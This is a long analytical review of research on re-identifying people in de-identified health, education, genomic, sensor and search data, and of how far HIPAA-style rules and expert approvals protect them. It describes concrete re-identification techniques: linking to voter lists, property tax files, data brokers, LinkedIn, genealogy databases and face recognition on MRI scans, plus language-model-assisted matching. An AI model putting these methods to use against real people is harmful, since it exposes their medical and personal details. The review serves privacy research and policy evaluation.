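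The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, concluded in *MBS/PBS data publication* that the department's checks before release were inadequate for such sensitive data. Nally (2018), in *Dept of Health to improve data privacy*, quotes the regulator's finding that the risk of identifying doctors was "not sufficiently low". Yet the regulator also decided that patients were not "reasonably identifiable", even though the team had already shown that they were. Team members complain about this in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019).

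| Dataset | Protection before release | Either HIPAA route, or an equivalent? | How the matches were checked | People identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts hospital data (1990s) | Names and addresses removed | No: full birth dates and ZIP codes remained | Press reports of Weld's hospital stay | 1, the only person sought |
| AOL searches (2006) | Usernames replaced by numbers | No | Reporters confirmed the match with the woman | 1 |
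| Netflix ratings (attack published 2008) | Names removed, perhaps a few ratings altered | No: dates remained | Not checked | 2 of 50 sought |
| Washington hospital data (2013) | Names and addresses removed | No: ZIP codes, ages in months and discharge months remained | A reporter reached 8 people, and all 8 matches were right | 35 of 81 sought |
| Australian medical bills (2017) | Numbers encrypted, dates shifted, some rare events removed | No: dates were finer than a year, and the regulator found the risk checks inadequate | Comparison with national billing counts | 7 matches from 43 searches, 3 or 4 probably right |

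### The 2011 review

El Emam and colleagues asked whether attacks like these showed a failure of de-identification standards or a failure to use them. They screened about 1,500 articles published by October 2010 and kept those in which somebody had re-identified people, leaving out studies that only estimated the risk. Fourteen attacks qualified, six of which involved health data. Researchers had carried out eleven of the fourteen to demonstrate or measure a risk.

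Eleven of the fourteen gave enough information to calculate a success rate. The average was 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 48%. For the attacks on health data it was 34%, with an interval from zero to 74%. These averages mean very little. In one attack, an expert witness named 18 of 20 patients from an Illinois cancer registry using only the type of cancer, ZIP code and date of diagnosis. The review counted another, Sweeney's identification of Weld, as one record out of 135,000, although she had not tried to identify the rest. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers were satisfied with a single record, and that their average is sensitive to unpublished attacks, since people may not bother to report failures and may prefer to hide successes.

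Only two of the fourteen datasets in the review had followed an existing standard. One was a sample of British census records. A team of statisticians had assessed and documented its re-identification risk, which the reviewers treat as equivalent to Expert Determination. Researchers compared the sample with a household survey and found 219 unique matches, but the statistics office could confirm only eight. The other dataset was a set of American hospital records that met Safe Harbor. Attackers correctly identified two of the 15,000 people in it.

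The review therefore shows that data without proper protection are easy to attack, but it provides almost no evidence about properly protected data. Its authors similarly called the evidence "insufficient to draw conclusions about the efficacy of de-identification methods". They had a commercial interest, since all of them did consulting work on de-identification, and a 2015 correction added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in the field. That is a reason to read their advice with some care, but the count of two in fourteen is easy to check against their table. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) still relies on the review's single result on health data.

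### Does de-identification work?

The legal scholar Paul Ohm had made the attacks famous among lawyers with *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010). He argued that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous but never both, and that privacy law should stop exempting data just because someone has removed the identifiers. His opponents feared that researchers would lose access to de-identified data if lawmakers agreed. Jane Yakowitz, a law professor, and Barth-Jones warned that this loss would be "nothing short of disastrous" for medical research, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data*.

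In 2014, Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in a paper subtitled *De-identification Does Work* that commentators had exaggerated what the attacks showed. They said that when a competent person de-identifies a dataset, the remaining risk is very low. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two Netflix attackers, and the computer scientist Edward Felten replied the same year in *No Silver Bullet*.

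Cavoukian and Castro treated the small number of people named in published attacks as a sign of low risk. Narayanan and Felten answered that researchers stop once they have made their point, so the number of people they name does not measure how many they could have named. This seems right, especially for the Weld and AOL cases. But it also weakens the case for using the 26% average as a measure of danger.

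The two sides also disagreed about who carries the burden of proof. Cavoukian and Castro held that an attack on badly prepared data shows only that someone should have prepared it better. Narayanan and Felten objected that publishers cannot repair a dataset after an attack the way a software company can repair a program, because people already have copies. They wanted evidence that a method would withstand future attackers, who will have more data to link.

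Cavoukian and Castro accepted that de-identification is much harder for high-dimensional data, meaning records with many fields, such as the Netflix ratings, so the two sides were closer on this point than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Felten replied that most datasets worth sharing are now of that kind. This turns the dispute about whether de-identification works into a question about what a particular file contains, which researchers can test. Sweeney (2018) caricatured the unhelpful version of the dispute on a slide about how many people could be re-identified under Safe Harbor, with one camp answering "Everyone!" and the other "Less than 1%".

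### Tests on data that met Safe Harbor

The figure of two people in 15,000 comes from *Harder Than You Think* (2011), by Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky, a study for the health information technology office of HHS. As Barth-Jones describes it, a team of statisticians took about 15,000 admission records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system, covering 2004 to 2009, and de-identified them under Safe Harbor. They then acted as an intruder willing to pay for a commercial marketing database, which is more complete than a voter list. Theirs had 30,000 records. They matched the two files on demographic details and sent the suspected matches to the hospital system, which had the real names.

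They suspected 20 matches, and two were correct, which is 0.013% of the patients. Under the most cautious assumptions about what an intruder might know, the team put the risk below 0.22%. An intruder without the hospital's help could not have told the two correct matches from the 18 false ones, so an insurer who acted on the list would have been wrong about nine in ten of the people on it.

*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, by Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues (2017), reported a much higher rate. The data came from an environmental study of 50 Californian homes, in which researchers had measured pollutants in air and dust and interviewed one adult in each home. Ten homes were in the rural town of Bolinas and 40 were in the city of Richmond, 32 of them in the Atchison Village housing cooperative and eight in the Liberty Village rental complex. HIPAA did not apply to the study,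 but the researchers wanted to share the data and wondered whether following Safe Harbor would be enough.

The researchers split into two teams. The scorers held the participants' names and prepared the de-identified file. The attackers received the file, without names or any location, and had to identify the participants. They began by sorting the records by community. Earlier publications from the study had named the communities and summarised the participants' age, sex, race and education, and the outdoor levels of fluoranthene, a pollutant. The attackers used these summaries to pick out all ten Bolinas records correctly. They then used home ownership to separate the Atchison Village records from those of the renters in Liberty Village.

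Next they bought the county's property tax file for Atchison Village, which cost $35, and matched homes by bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. A data broker's website supplied the names of 1,290 adults who had lived at those addresses in 2006, with their birth years and the years they moved in. A program inferred sex from first names and ethnicity from surnames, and compared all these details with the study file.

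When the file gave exact years of birth, as Safe Harbor permits, the attackers claimed 11 unique matches in Atchison Village. Eight were right, which is 25% of the 32 participants there. For 15 of the 32 (47%), the attackers could narrow the choice to fewer than five named people, including the participant. When the scorers replaced birth years with ranges of ten or twenty years, the attackers correctly named only one person. They got no reliable matches in the other two communities with either version, so the rate of correct matches with exact birth years was 16% across all 50 homes.

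Sweeney and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the HHS study's to the fields used. Kwok and Lafky used only demographic details, while the environmental file also described people's houses, which Safe Harbor does not mention and which tax offices publish next to owners' names. The fields must explain part of the gap, but they can't explain all of it, because the attack failed completely in Bolinas, which had the most distinctive houses of the three communities, with 90% unique on bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. The attackers had taken the Bolinas housing details from a website several years after the study, and their list of residents included only five of the ten participants. The list for Liberty Village, where flats were interchangeable and tenants moved often, included only three participants, while the list for Atchison Village included all 32 participants there.

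The small population also made participants easier to identify. If the 1,290 adults in Atchison Village were spread evenly over 70 birth years, two sexes, two ethnic groups and three periods of moving in, each of the 840 combinations would contain about one and a half people, before housing details are considered. Three-digit ZIP code areas, by comparison, often hold hundreds of thousands of people. The environmental file contained no ZIP codes, so it was stricter than Safe Harbor on location, but the study's publications had already revealed where participants lived. Safe Harbor's list restricts what a file contains, and the publisher's other disclosures count only if the publisher actually knows they would identify someone.

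Finally, the two percentages have different denominators. Kwok and Lafky divided by every patient in the file, including those nobody could have matched because they were absent from the marketing database. The 25% is the rate in one community where the attackers had a complete list of residents. It is a fair estimate for a small study of a known place but a poor one for a large hospital file. It is also imprecise, because it is based on only 32 people.

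*Re-Identification of Maine and Vermont Health Data* (Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the newspaper attack on hospital records from two more states. In Vermont, 16 of the 47 people named in news stories matched a single record in the file the state released. After the researchers reduced the data to the Safe Harbor standard, five still did (10.6%), a drop of about two-thirds. In Maine, eight matches remained (about 3%). These are unique matches, not confirmed identities, and coincidental matches are more likely without exact dates or ZIP codes. Safe Harbor gives a great deal of protection to a patient nobody is looking for, but considerably less to one whose accident was in the news.

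### Data the list did not foresee

All these tests used tables of facts about people. Hospitals and researchers now also share scans, genomes and readings from wearable sensors, which literature reviews tend to leave out. El Emam and colleagues excluded genomic data, and *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, which searched the literature up to November 2024, excluded images and signals. Safe Harbor names few of these kinds of data directly, though three of its items might apply, depending on how one reads them: "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", "full face photographic images and any comparable images", and the catch-all for any other unique characteristic.

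An MRI scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so ordinary software can reconstruct the patient's face from it. Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested whether such reconstructions can identify people in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019). They photographed 84 volunteers who had had scans, reconstructed their faces from the scans, and used a commercial face-recognition program to match the two sets of images. The program's first choice was correct for 70 of the 84 (83%). Choosing among 84 people is far easier than searching the photographs of a whole city, but an attacker who already suspects that certain people took part in a study would have a similarly short list.

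The phrase "any comparable images" plausibly covers the reconstructed face. It less clearly covers the scan itself, which shows slices of tissue until someone uses software to reconstruct the face. Many research groups already remove the face from scans before sharing them. Schwarz's team tested this practice in 2021 with 157 volunteers and better recognition methods. The program matched 97% of the unaltered scans to the right photographs, and still matched between 28% and 38% after the face had been removed with popular tools. A hospital that relied on one of these tools could reasonably believe it had complied with the list while leaving about a third of the patients recognisable.

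Liangyuan Na and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, used a US government health survey whose participants had worn motion sensors for a week. They trained a program on part of each person's readings and six demographic details, then gave it other readings from the same week to match. It found the right record for about 95% of adults and 87% of children in the 2003–2004 survey. This is less alarming than the figures suggest, because the program matched people to record numbers, not names. A real attacker would also need movement data with the same person's name attached, preferably from around the same time, from a source such as an employer's fitness scheme or the device's manufacturer.

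The list doesn't mention movement. A way of walking could count as a biometric identifier, and a week of readings is certainly a unique characteristic, but if the catch-all covered such readings, it would also cover almost any detailed record and forbid most research data. Later work suggests the problem extends well beyond step counts. In *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, Lucy Chikwetu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 studies and found that programs typically recognised people correctly 86% to 100% of the time, sometimes from a few seconds of a signal such as a heart trace. Most of these programs had earlier readings from the same people to compare with, so putting a name to a record would still require a named source.

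Such sources already exist for genomes. Men usually inherit their surname and their Y chromosome from their fathers, and amateur genealogists post surnames next to genetic markers from that chromosome. Melissa Gymrek and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, searched two free genealogy databases and estimated that this would reveal the surname of about 12% of white American men. Adding a year of birth and a state to the surname narrowed the typical list to about a dozen men. The team then took anonymous genomes from a public research collection and used family trees and online records to identify nearly 50 people, including relatives of the men whose surnames they had inferred.

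Safe Harbor permits the year of birth and the state. It forbids names, but the surname was not in the file. Its list of identifiers does not mention DNA, and whether a genome is a "biometric identifier" or a unique characteristic is again a matter of interpretation. After the attack, the US National Institutes of Health moved participants' ages out of the public part of the collection, which made this method harder. But the genealogy databases kept growing. In 2018 Yaniv Erlich, who had led the earlier work, and colleagues analysed one with 1.28 million people and found that about 60% of searches for an American of European descent would turn up a third cousin or closer relative. Such searches work for women as well as men, and the person sought need never have joined a database. Californian police had used the same approach that April to find a suspect in a series of murders from the 1970s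 and 1980s.

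## Datasets that experts approved, and how those judgments fared

Only one of the fourteen attacked datasets in the 2011 review had gone through anything like an Expert Determination. Researchers have since attacked or tested several other datasets that qualified people had approved. The results varied, and the clearest failure happened because the experts misjudged what an attacker could look up.

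### How an expert reaches a determination

HHS prescribes no method, but experts tend to follow similar steps. They start with the recipient, since the regulation covers only what an "anticipated recipient" could do. A determination can set narrow terms for that recipient. For the drug study *Semaglutide use linked to lower COVID-19 and influenza severity* (2026), researchers analysed hospital records on one company's platform under an Expert Determination that bars them from passing the raw records to anyone else. The records contained no names or precise locations, and irreversible codes replaced the patient numbers.

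The expert then decides who might attack the data and what they would know. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology* (Sondeck and Laurent, 2025) describes three standard attackers. A "prosecutor" knows that a particular person is in the file, a "journalist" does not, and a "marketer" wants to identify as many people as possible. For health data, experts commonly assume an attacker with a voter list. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* reports that some legal scholars would count only public sources of this kind, which would leave out whatever a neighbour or relative knows. Sondeck and Laurent also point out that an attacker can use any file that names people and shares fields with the data, so it is very hard to say which population the expert should measure against.

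With those choices made, the expert estimates the risk. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, give the usual formula:

R = P(A) × P(D|A)

P(A) is the chance that somebody attacks the data, and P(D|A) is the chance that an attack succeeds if it happens. An attack here includes a leak, or an analyst happening to recognise somebody. Contracts, audits and locked-down computers reduce P(A), while removing or blurring details reduces P(D|A).

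Suppose each patient in a file shares an age band, sex and region with nine others. An attacker who finds the right group has a one in ten chance of picking the right record. If the recipient's safeguards hold the chance of an attack to 0.3, a common default, the risk is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the file passes a threshold of 0.05. If the hospital wants to put the same file on a public website, the expert has to assume that somebody will attack it, so the risk is 0.1 and the file fails. The expert then widens the age bands or drops a field, and recalculates until each group holds at least 20 people.

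HHS declined to put a number in the regulation, but experts usually set a threshold themselves, and they tend to take it from earlier statistical practice. The most common threshold, 0.09, is about one divided by 11. The US agency that runs Medicare does not publish counts of patients below 11, and the European Medicines Agency later adopted 0.09 for the clinical trial reports it makes public. Similarly, a threshold of 0.05 means a smallest group of 20. Both thresholds are much looser than the 0.01 that HHS once mentioned as an example, and neither is based on measurements of how often people attack data or how much harm follows.

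Sondeck and Laurent object that the formula treats all disclosures alike, so learning that somebody had a cold counts as much as learning that they have HIV. They would multiply the likelihood of an attack by the severity of its effect on the person. They also show how an attacker can succeed without finding the right record. In their example, three men in their twenties share the same quasi-identifiers, and all three had colds. The group is 3-anonymous, but anyone who knows that a man belongs to it can infer his diagnosis.

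### The Heritage Health Prize

The best-documented use of this procedure was for a contest that the Heritage Provider Network, a Californian health care company, launched in April 2011. The company offered $3 million to whoever could best predict from patients' insurance claims how many days they would spend in hospital the following year. Entrants anywhere could download the data if they agreed not to identify anyone. El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012), in *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, describe how they prepared the file, which covered 113,000 patients and about 2.7 million claims over three years.

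They set a threshold of 0.05, which they considered consistent with Safe Harbor, and assumed that an attack was certain, setting P(A) to 1 in the formula. They modelled three attackers: a neighbour who knows some of a patient's medical history, somebody with a voter list, and somebody with California's database of hospital stays. The neighbour was the hardest to model, because a patient may have dozens of claims and the risk depends on how many the neighbour knows.

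When the estimated risk from an attack was above the threshold, the team altered the data and measured again. The published file gave ages in ten-year bands, sorted diagnoses into broad groups, and replaced dates with the time since a patient's first claim of the year. The final estimate was 0.0084, about a sixth of the threshold and equal to the chance of picking the right person at random from a group of 119. An attacker who made a guess for every patient would be right about 950 times but wouldn't know which guesses were right. The risk stayed acceptable when the team simulated attacks and varied its assumptions. Some of the team worked for Heritage or for Kaggle, the company that hosted the contest, so some of the people vouching for the file also needed it to be released.

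Narayanan, an outsider, had already analyzed the data in *An Adversarial Analysis of the Reidentifiability of the Heritage Health Prize Dataset* (2011). He began with the doctors, whom the file listed under code numbers. Doctors who treat many of the same patients probably work in the same place, so he grouped them by the patients they shared, and the groups probably corresponded to hospitals. He judged that enough outside information existed to identify most of those hospitals, and possibly some individual doctors.

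This matters for patients because the file did not say where they lived. Suppose the 119 people who resemble a given patient are spread evenly over 20 hospitals, and the attacker knows which one the patient used. Only about six candidates remain, and the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.84% to about 17%. This example is hypothetical, and identifying a hospital does not identify a patient, so Narayanan's finding doesn't refute the estimate of 0.0084. But it shows that the estimate applies only to attackers who start with patients. An attacker could recover the location from a pattern across thousands of records, which a field-by-field review of quasi-identifiers would probably miss.

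### Comparing the two routes on the same people

Safe Harbor and expert judgment are hard to compare because they have mostly been studied on different datasets. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt University, however, measured different policies on the same populations.

Benitez and Malin found that risk differs more between states when the attacker has to obtain a real voter list. West Virginia charged $17,000 for its list, with which an attacker would have singled out about one person in a Safe Harbor file covering the state. In a limited data set, which keeps exact dates and smaller areas, the attacker would have singled out about 55 people with the same list, at roughly $309 each. Benitez and Malin concluded that organisations should estimate the risk locally before sharing data. An expert can consider a list's price, as HHS suggests, but a state can change its fees at any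 time, and a buyer can pass the list on.

Benitez, Grigorios Loukides and Malin then treated the risk under Safe Harbor as an upper limit. In *Beyond Safe Harbor* (2010), they wrote a program that searches for other ways of coarsening the same details without exceeding that limit. Each policy sets the level of detail for every field, such as whether age appears in single years or five-year bands, and whether race is exact or grouped into a few broad categories. Making a field coarser never raises the risk, so once the program finds a policy within the limit, it can accept every coarser version without measuring it. On about 3,000 patient records from Vanderbilt's medical centre and a public census extract, it found many acceptable alternatives.

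In *Never Too Old for Anonymity* (2011), Malin, Benitez and Daniel Masys studied patient groups at five medical centres, where the re-identification risk under Safe Harbor ranged from 0.01% to 0.19%. Safe Harbor forbids publishing exact ages over 89, which are valuable to anyone studying very old patients. They showed that a centre could publish these ages at no greater risk if it made other details less precise.

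These results are good evidence that the Safe Harbor list is an inefficient way to reach a given level of protection, but weaker evidence that experts protect people better. The comparison covers only demographic details, so a policy with "no more risk than Safe Harbor" fails, like the list, to account for the rest of the record. If attackers learn to use the diagnoses, files released under either become riskier, but the calculated risk stays the same.

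Hospitals that want to combine records on the same patient without exchanging names often use tokens, which are codes computed from details such as name and date of birth. Safe Harbor forbids codes derived from a patient's details, so an expert has to approve them. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (2025) tested six ways of building tokens on samples of 25 million people from the voter lists of Florida, North Carolina and Ohio. Each record also showed gender, year of birth and a three-digit ZIP code. One kind of token allowed no re-identifications, four exposed between 0.6% and 2% of the people, and the last exposed 45%. An expert who approved tokens as a category would have approved all six kinds despite these differences in risk.

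### The EdX student records

The strongest case against expert approval comes from edX, an online course platform that Harvard and MIT founded. Nearly 600,000 people registered for the two universities' first 17 courses on the platform, and in 2014 the universities published a dataset on 476,532 of them, covering 16 courses. It gave each student's gender, year of birth, country, level of education, courses, grades and number of forum posts, and whether they had earned a certificate.

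The universities considered the records subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which restricts the release of student records. Their research team, guided by the universities' lawyers, chose 5-anonymity to comply. According to Cohen, Harvard professors of computer science and statistics with expertise in privacy oversaw the work. They documented their methods and found a "low probability that the dataset will be re-identified".

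The team made the records 5-anonymous on two sets of fields separately, but not on all the fields together. Within each course, every student shared gender, year of birth, country and number of forum posts with at least four others. Every student also shared their combination of courses with at least four others. The team had not checked whether someone who knew both kinds of fact could identify students by combining them.

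The published file did not even meet the separate requirements. Cohen found 245 students whose combination of courses was unique, and 753 who shared theirs with fewer than four others. He suspects this happened because the team protected the combinations of courses first and then deleted some rows to protect the other details. If five students share a combination and a later step deletes one student's enrolment in one of those courses, only four still match.

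On all the fields combined, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique, and 15.3% were in groups smaller than five. The team had never promised protection on the combination, though it accepted that each of the fields might be public. An attacker could be sure of fewer matches than these figures suggest, because many students had left their gender, year of birth or education blank. A woman who seems to match a unique record might actually belong to another record with blanks in it. When Cohen treated each blank as matching any value, 9,125 students were still unique.

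The team had also left level of education and course certificates off its list of quasi-identifiers, though both are easy to find because people put them on LinkedIn. Cohen calls the omission of certificates "particularly indefensible", since EdX and LinkedIn were then working together to let students display them. About a third of the 16,224 students who had earned at least one certificate had a unique combination of certificates, education and basic demographic details. With blanks treated cautiously, the number fell to 732, of whom 333 had also failed to complete some other course. An employer who recognised one of those 333 would learn about the uncompleted course, which the applicant had left off their CV.

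Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's search tools for recruiters. He searched for 135 students who could be singled out by their certificates and at most one demographic detail, and identified three. All three had enrolled in a course they did not complete. His university's ethics board told him not to contact them, so he had to estimate his confidence, at 90 to 95%. The main uncertainty was whether he had correctly worked out ages and locations from people's education and employment. The certificates were not in doubt, because EdX signs them digitally. There was a 0.1% to 1% chance that the true match was a student missing from the published file.

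Three out of 135 is a low yield, and Cohen's limited subscription hid many profiles from him. Narayanan and Felten argued in *No silver bullet* that a low count in a demonstration does not prove that the risk is low. Nor does the count of 33,925 unique records mean that an attacker could name that many people. The demonstration does establish that the experts had overlooked a cheap and obvious source. Harvard and MIT accepted this, and promptly replaced the file with a heavily redacted one when Cohen reported the first match.

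This was not legally an Expert Determination, since HIPAA did not apply and nobody certified the data under it. Cohen argues that it came very close, because the people were qualified, they documented their analysis, and the main difference was that they called the risk "low" where HIPAA requires "very small". A more serious difficulty is that HIPAA's full wording, which *Informing the Public* (Barth-Jones, 2020) reproduces, requires the expert to consider the data in combination with "other reasonably available information", and a certificate on a LinkedIn profile is certainly that. A defender of the expert route could say that a determination that ignored such information was never a proper one.

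This defence would excuse almost any failure, because a successful attack nearly always uses information that the expert should have considered. A hospital has to decide whether to rely on an expert before anyone attacks the data. At that point, the EdX team had the credentials, legal advice and paperwork that a regulator would look for. The case is therefore good evidence about the kind of judgment that HIPAA relies on. Searching LinkedIn for a few of the students would have exposed the mistake in an afternoon, so checks like this may be an easy remedy.

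### Asking intruders to check

In a motivated intruder test, testers with ordinary resources systematically try to re-identify people in a dataset, and someone who holds the real names checks their matches where possible. d'Entremont and colleagues summarise three earlier tests of data that specialists had prepared, and the results differed greatly.

One test concerned a clinical trial report that had gone through the European Medicines Agency's anonymisation process. Testers spent 170 hours looking for 500 American patients. They found six suspected matches and had little confidence in any of them.

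Britain's Office for National Statistics commissioned a harder test of two household surveys. The testers knew who had taken part, as a friend or colleague might. In the Labour Force Survey, they correctly matched six of 50 people using free information, and 12 after spending about £13 per person on commercial data. In a survey of household spending, they knew only the participants' addresses and made one correct match. When they added a code for the small area where each household lived, they correctly matched 18.

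The statistics office also tested its outputs from the 2021 census on 30 of its own staff, who made 81 claims to have identified someone, of which 40 were correct. Most of the claims concerned family and friends, so the staff did best when using personal knowledge, which experts find hardest to model.

### The European Commission's rules for Google's search data

The largest test so far, in autumn 2026, was of a regulator's fixed measures, so it involved both checklists and expert judgment. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Alphabet must first anonymise the searchers' data, and the European Commission decided how on 16 July 2026.

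Much of the decision consists of numerical limits. Alphabet must remove account and device identifiers and keep only the day of each search. It must delete any query containing a name or other specific term unless more than 50 signed-in users searched for that term in the previous 13 months. It must also delete unusually long queries. It may give locations only by statistical region, typically a city or a group of districts, and every combination of day, language, region and device must cover at least 1,000 signed-in users. It must break up search histories so that no more than three related queries stay together. The recipients must keep the data separate from everything else they hold, submit to audits, and not try to identify anyone.

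The Commission's draft in April had set the minimum group at 50 users, which it later raised to 1,000. Alphabet had 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts work for at least two months on a week of Irish data prepared under the draft rules. It reported that they could identify several people in under two hours. The Commission doubted that these tests were realistic but tightened several measures in response.

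The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also commented on the draft. In a letter of 5 May, the EDPB (2026) accepted that contracts could deal with some remaining risk, as long as changes to the data themselves removed most of the risk and the overall risk was "in practice, insignificant". It warned that the measures might not be sufficient elsewhere and that its comments were not a general endorsement. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board called the record of users' clicks "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to it. The final decision includes some of the board's requests, such as deleting timestamps, but published accounts of it do not mention noise. Peter Craddock, the lawyer in Rijo's title, argues that the board held the Commission to a looser standard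 than the one in the board's own draft guidelines of July.

### What the intruders found

d'Entremont and colleagues had six testers, who worked from 19 October to 9 November on six months of searches from France, Spain, Poland, Germany, Ireland and Belgium. They mostly started with people whose movements were public, such as speakers at conferences. Somebody who travels from a small town to a conference abroad might look up the library's opening hours back home, in a language that few people at the venue speak. The testers compiled profiles from public sources and used Google's Gemini model to search the data for queries that fitted. They sent each suspected match to Google, which compared it with the name on the account and reported totals only.

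| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 98,501 |
| Suspected match sent to Google | 1,972 |
| At least one search correctly matched | 93 |
| Wrong | 1,118 |
| Google could not tell | 761 |

The 93 correct matches amount to 0.094% of the people targeted. Each took about three hours of work, including planning, or €105 at average European labour costs. The researchers concede that this would not deter anybody. An attacker without Google's help could not tell the 93 correct matches from the other 1,879, which is a better protection. Even a correct match usually revealed just one short group of searches.

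Most of the work ran automatically. When people reviewed Gemini's suggestions before submitting them, 11.3% of the claims that Google could settle were correct, and the testers identified 0.045% of their targets. Without that review, only 5.2% were correct, but the testers identified 0.122%. (They also improved their methods and changed their targets along the way, so automation may not explain the whole difference.)

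### Where the threshold came from

Whether 0.094% is acceptable depends on the threshold, which the researchers put at 0.47%. They reached it in four steps.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest threshold in existing standards | One person in 20 | 5% |
| Allow for errors in the data and for matches that nobody can verify | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.23 | About 1% |
| Allow for safeguards: a 0.3 chance of a deliberate attack and a 0.126 chance of a breach | Solve 1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) = 0.01 | V = 2.35% |
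| Share this among five separate teams of attackers | Simulation, close to 2.35% ÷ 5 | 0.47% |

V is the share of people whom attackers could identify if they tried. The second step makes the threshold stricter because a test counts only verified matches, which are fewer than the correct ones. Its figure of 23% comes from the paper on the clinical trial report. That paper gives the same percentage for Sweeney's attack on the Washington hospital data, where it counts everyone the reporter did not reach as unverified. If the 23% comes from that attack, it measures unanswered calls more than wrong matches. The mistake would not favour Google, because a higher figure would have produced a looser threshold.

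Either of two changes in assumptions would reverse the result. The first is to count every unclear match as correct, which gives 0.867%, well over the 0.47% threshold. This is implausible, because about half of the 761 unclear matches would have to be correct to reach the threshold, and only 8% of the clear ones were. The second is to assume 25 attacking teams, which lowers each team's share of the 2.35% to 0.094%, exactly what this team achieved. The researchers call 25 "not an implausible number" but unlikely. Their simulation also assumes that the teams would mostly find different people, whereas real teams using similar methods would probably keep finding the same ones.

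The average observed rate stays below the threshold even if the safeguards are weaker than assumed. If the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.32%. If an attack is certain, it drops to about 0.2% for each of five teams, still twice the observed rate. Individual results varied, however, and one automated run on 7,029 people at events identified 0.327% of them, above the 0.32% threshold.

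A more basic problem is that the six countries have about 255 million residents, so a rate of 0.47% would allow one team to identify 1.2 million people. Even the observed rate would mean about 240,000, though that is probably an overestimate because the testers chose people with unusually full public profiles. But the calculation starts from a 5% figure taken from standards for sharing ordinary datasets, and a percentage that seems tiny for a hospital's records permits a very large number of identifications in a population this large. The EDPB's draft guidelines, as d'Entremont and colleagues read them, require the risk to be insignificant for every user, not just on average.

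### What the measures and the test left out

The Commission's measures protect only the people who search, so a query about a neighbour's illness may stay in the data with the neighbour's name if more than 50 users have searched for that name. The Commission acknowledges this, and the EDPB agreed that the requirement to anonymise covers only the searchers. Everyone else must rely on general data protection law, which still applies to recipients of the data. The measures also contain no test for inference, that is, learning something about a person without finding their record.

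The test had gaps. The researchers assumed that Google's software catches nearly all the names it is supposed to remove, and did not try to identify people from any it missed. They calculate that it would have to catch at least 88% of these names, or 97.6% after the same adjustments for errors and verification as in the threshold, but they did not know how many it actually catches. Their ethics board ruled out attempts to identify friends and relatives, which had accounted for most of the claims in the British census test. They also had no search logs of their own to compare with Google's, whereas a competing search engine would have millions, and only the contract and audits would stop it from using them. They tried to identify the people behind 24 unusual searches or groups of searches, but found only two suspected matches, too few for Google to check.

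Alphabet paid for the study, supplied the computing environment and was the only party able to check the matches. According to the paper, Alphabet had no other part in the design, analysis or writing. Alphabet had told the Commission that the draft measures were unsafe, and stricter ones would give its competitors less useful data. The low rate of identification therefore hardly helps Alphabet's case, but the criticism of the measures does.

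The researchers also have interests. Five of the seven list an affiliation with Woodway Assurance, a company in Ontario, and the paper has no separate statement of competing interests. One of the five is Khaled El Emam, who also led the 2011 review and the work on the Heritage data. He and Lisa Pilgram, another of the paper's authors, wrote a handbook that includes the estimates of 0.3 and 0.126 for the chance of an attack. Ontario's privacy regulator also uses 0.3, but the paper cites only the handbook for 0.126, where the figure is derived from breaches of American health data.

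## Experiments with language models and automated agents

The testers who attacked Google's search data left most of the searching to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. Such models can read a doctor's notes or a forum post and use details that older matching programs could not handle. Developers can also connect a model to a web browser and other tools to make an agent that can carry out a long search without a person directing each step. In 2026 several teams measured how much these models and agents help attackers, and others measured how much they help the people who remove identifiers.

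### Hospital notes

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used free tool that finds names, dates and similar items by rules and word lists. They trained a language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, their borough, whether their ZIP code was rich or poor, whether their insurance was public or private, and the year and month of the note.

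The team scored the borough predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"). For Brooklyn, this is the chance that the model rates a random patient from the borough as more likely to live there than a random patient from elsewhere. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. The model scored 82.78% with the original notes, which included addresses, and 78.35% with the scrubbed notes, so Philter had removed little of what the notes revealed about where people lived. Given only the diagnosis, the model still scored 58.57%, because some illnesses are more common in some neighbourhoods.

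To estimate how often the predictions would identify the right patient, the team assumed an attacker who has a complete list of the patients and all six facts about each. The attacker keeps everyone who fits the predictions and picks one at random. The best version of this attack chose the right patient 0.34% of the time. Always guessing the most common value of each fact succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, about 1/37 as often.

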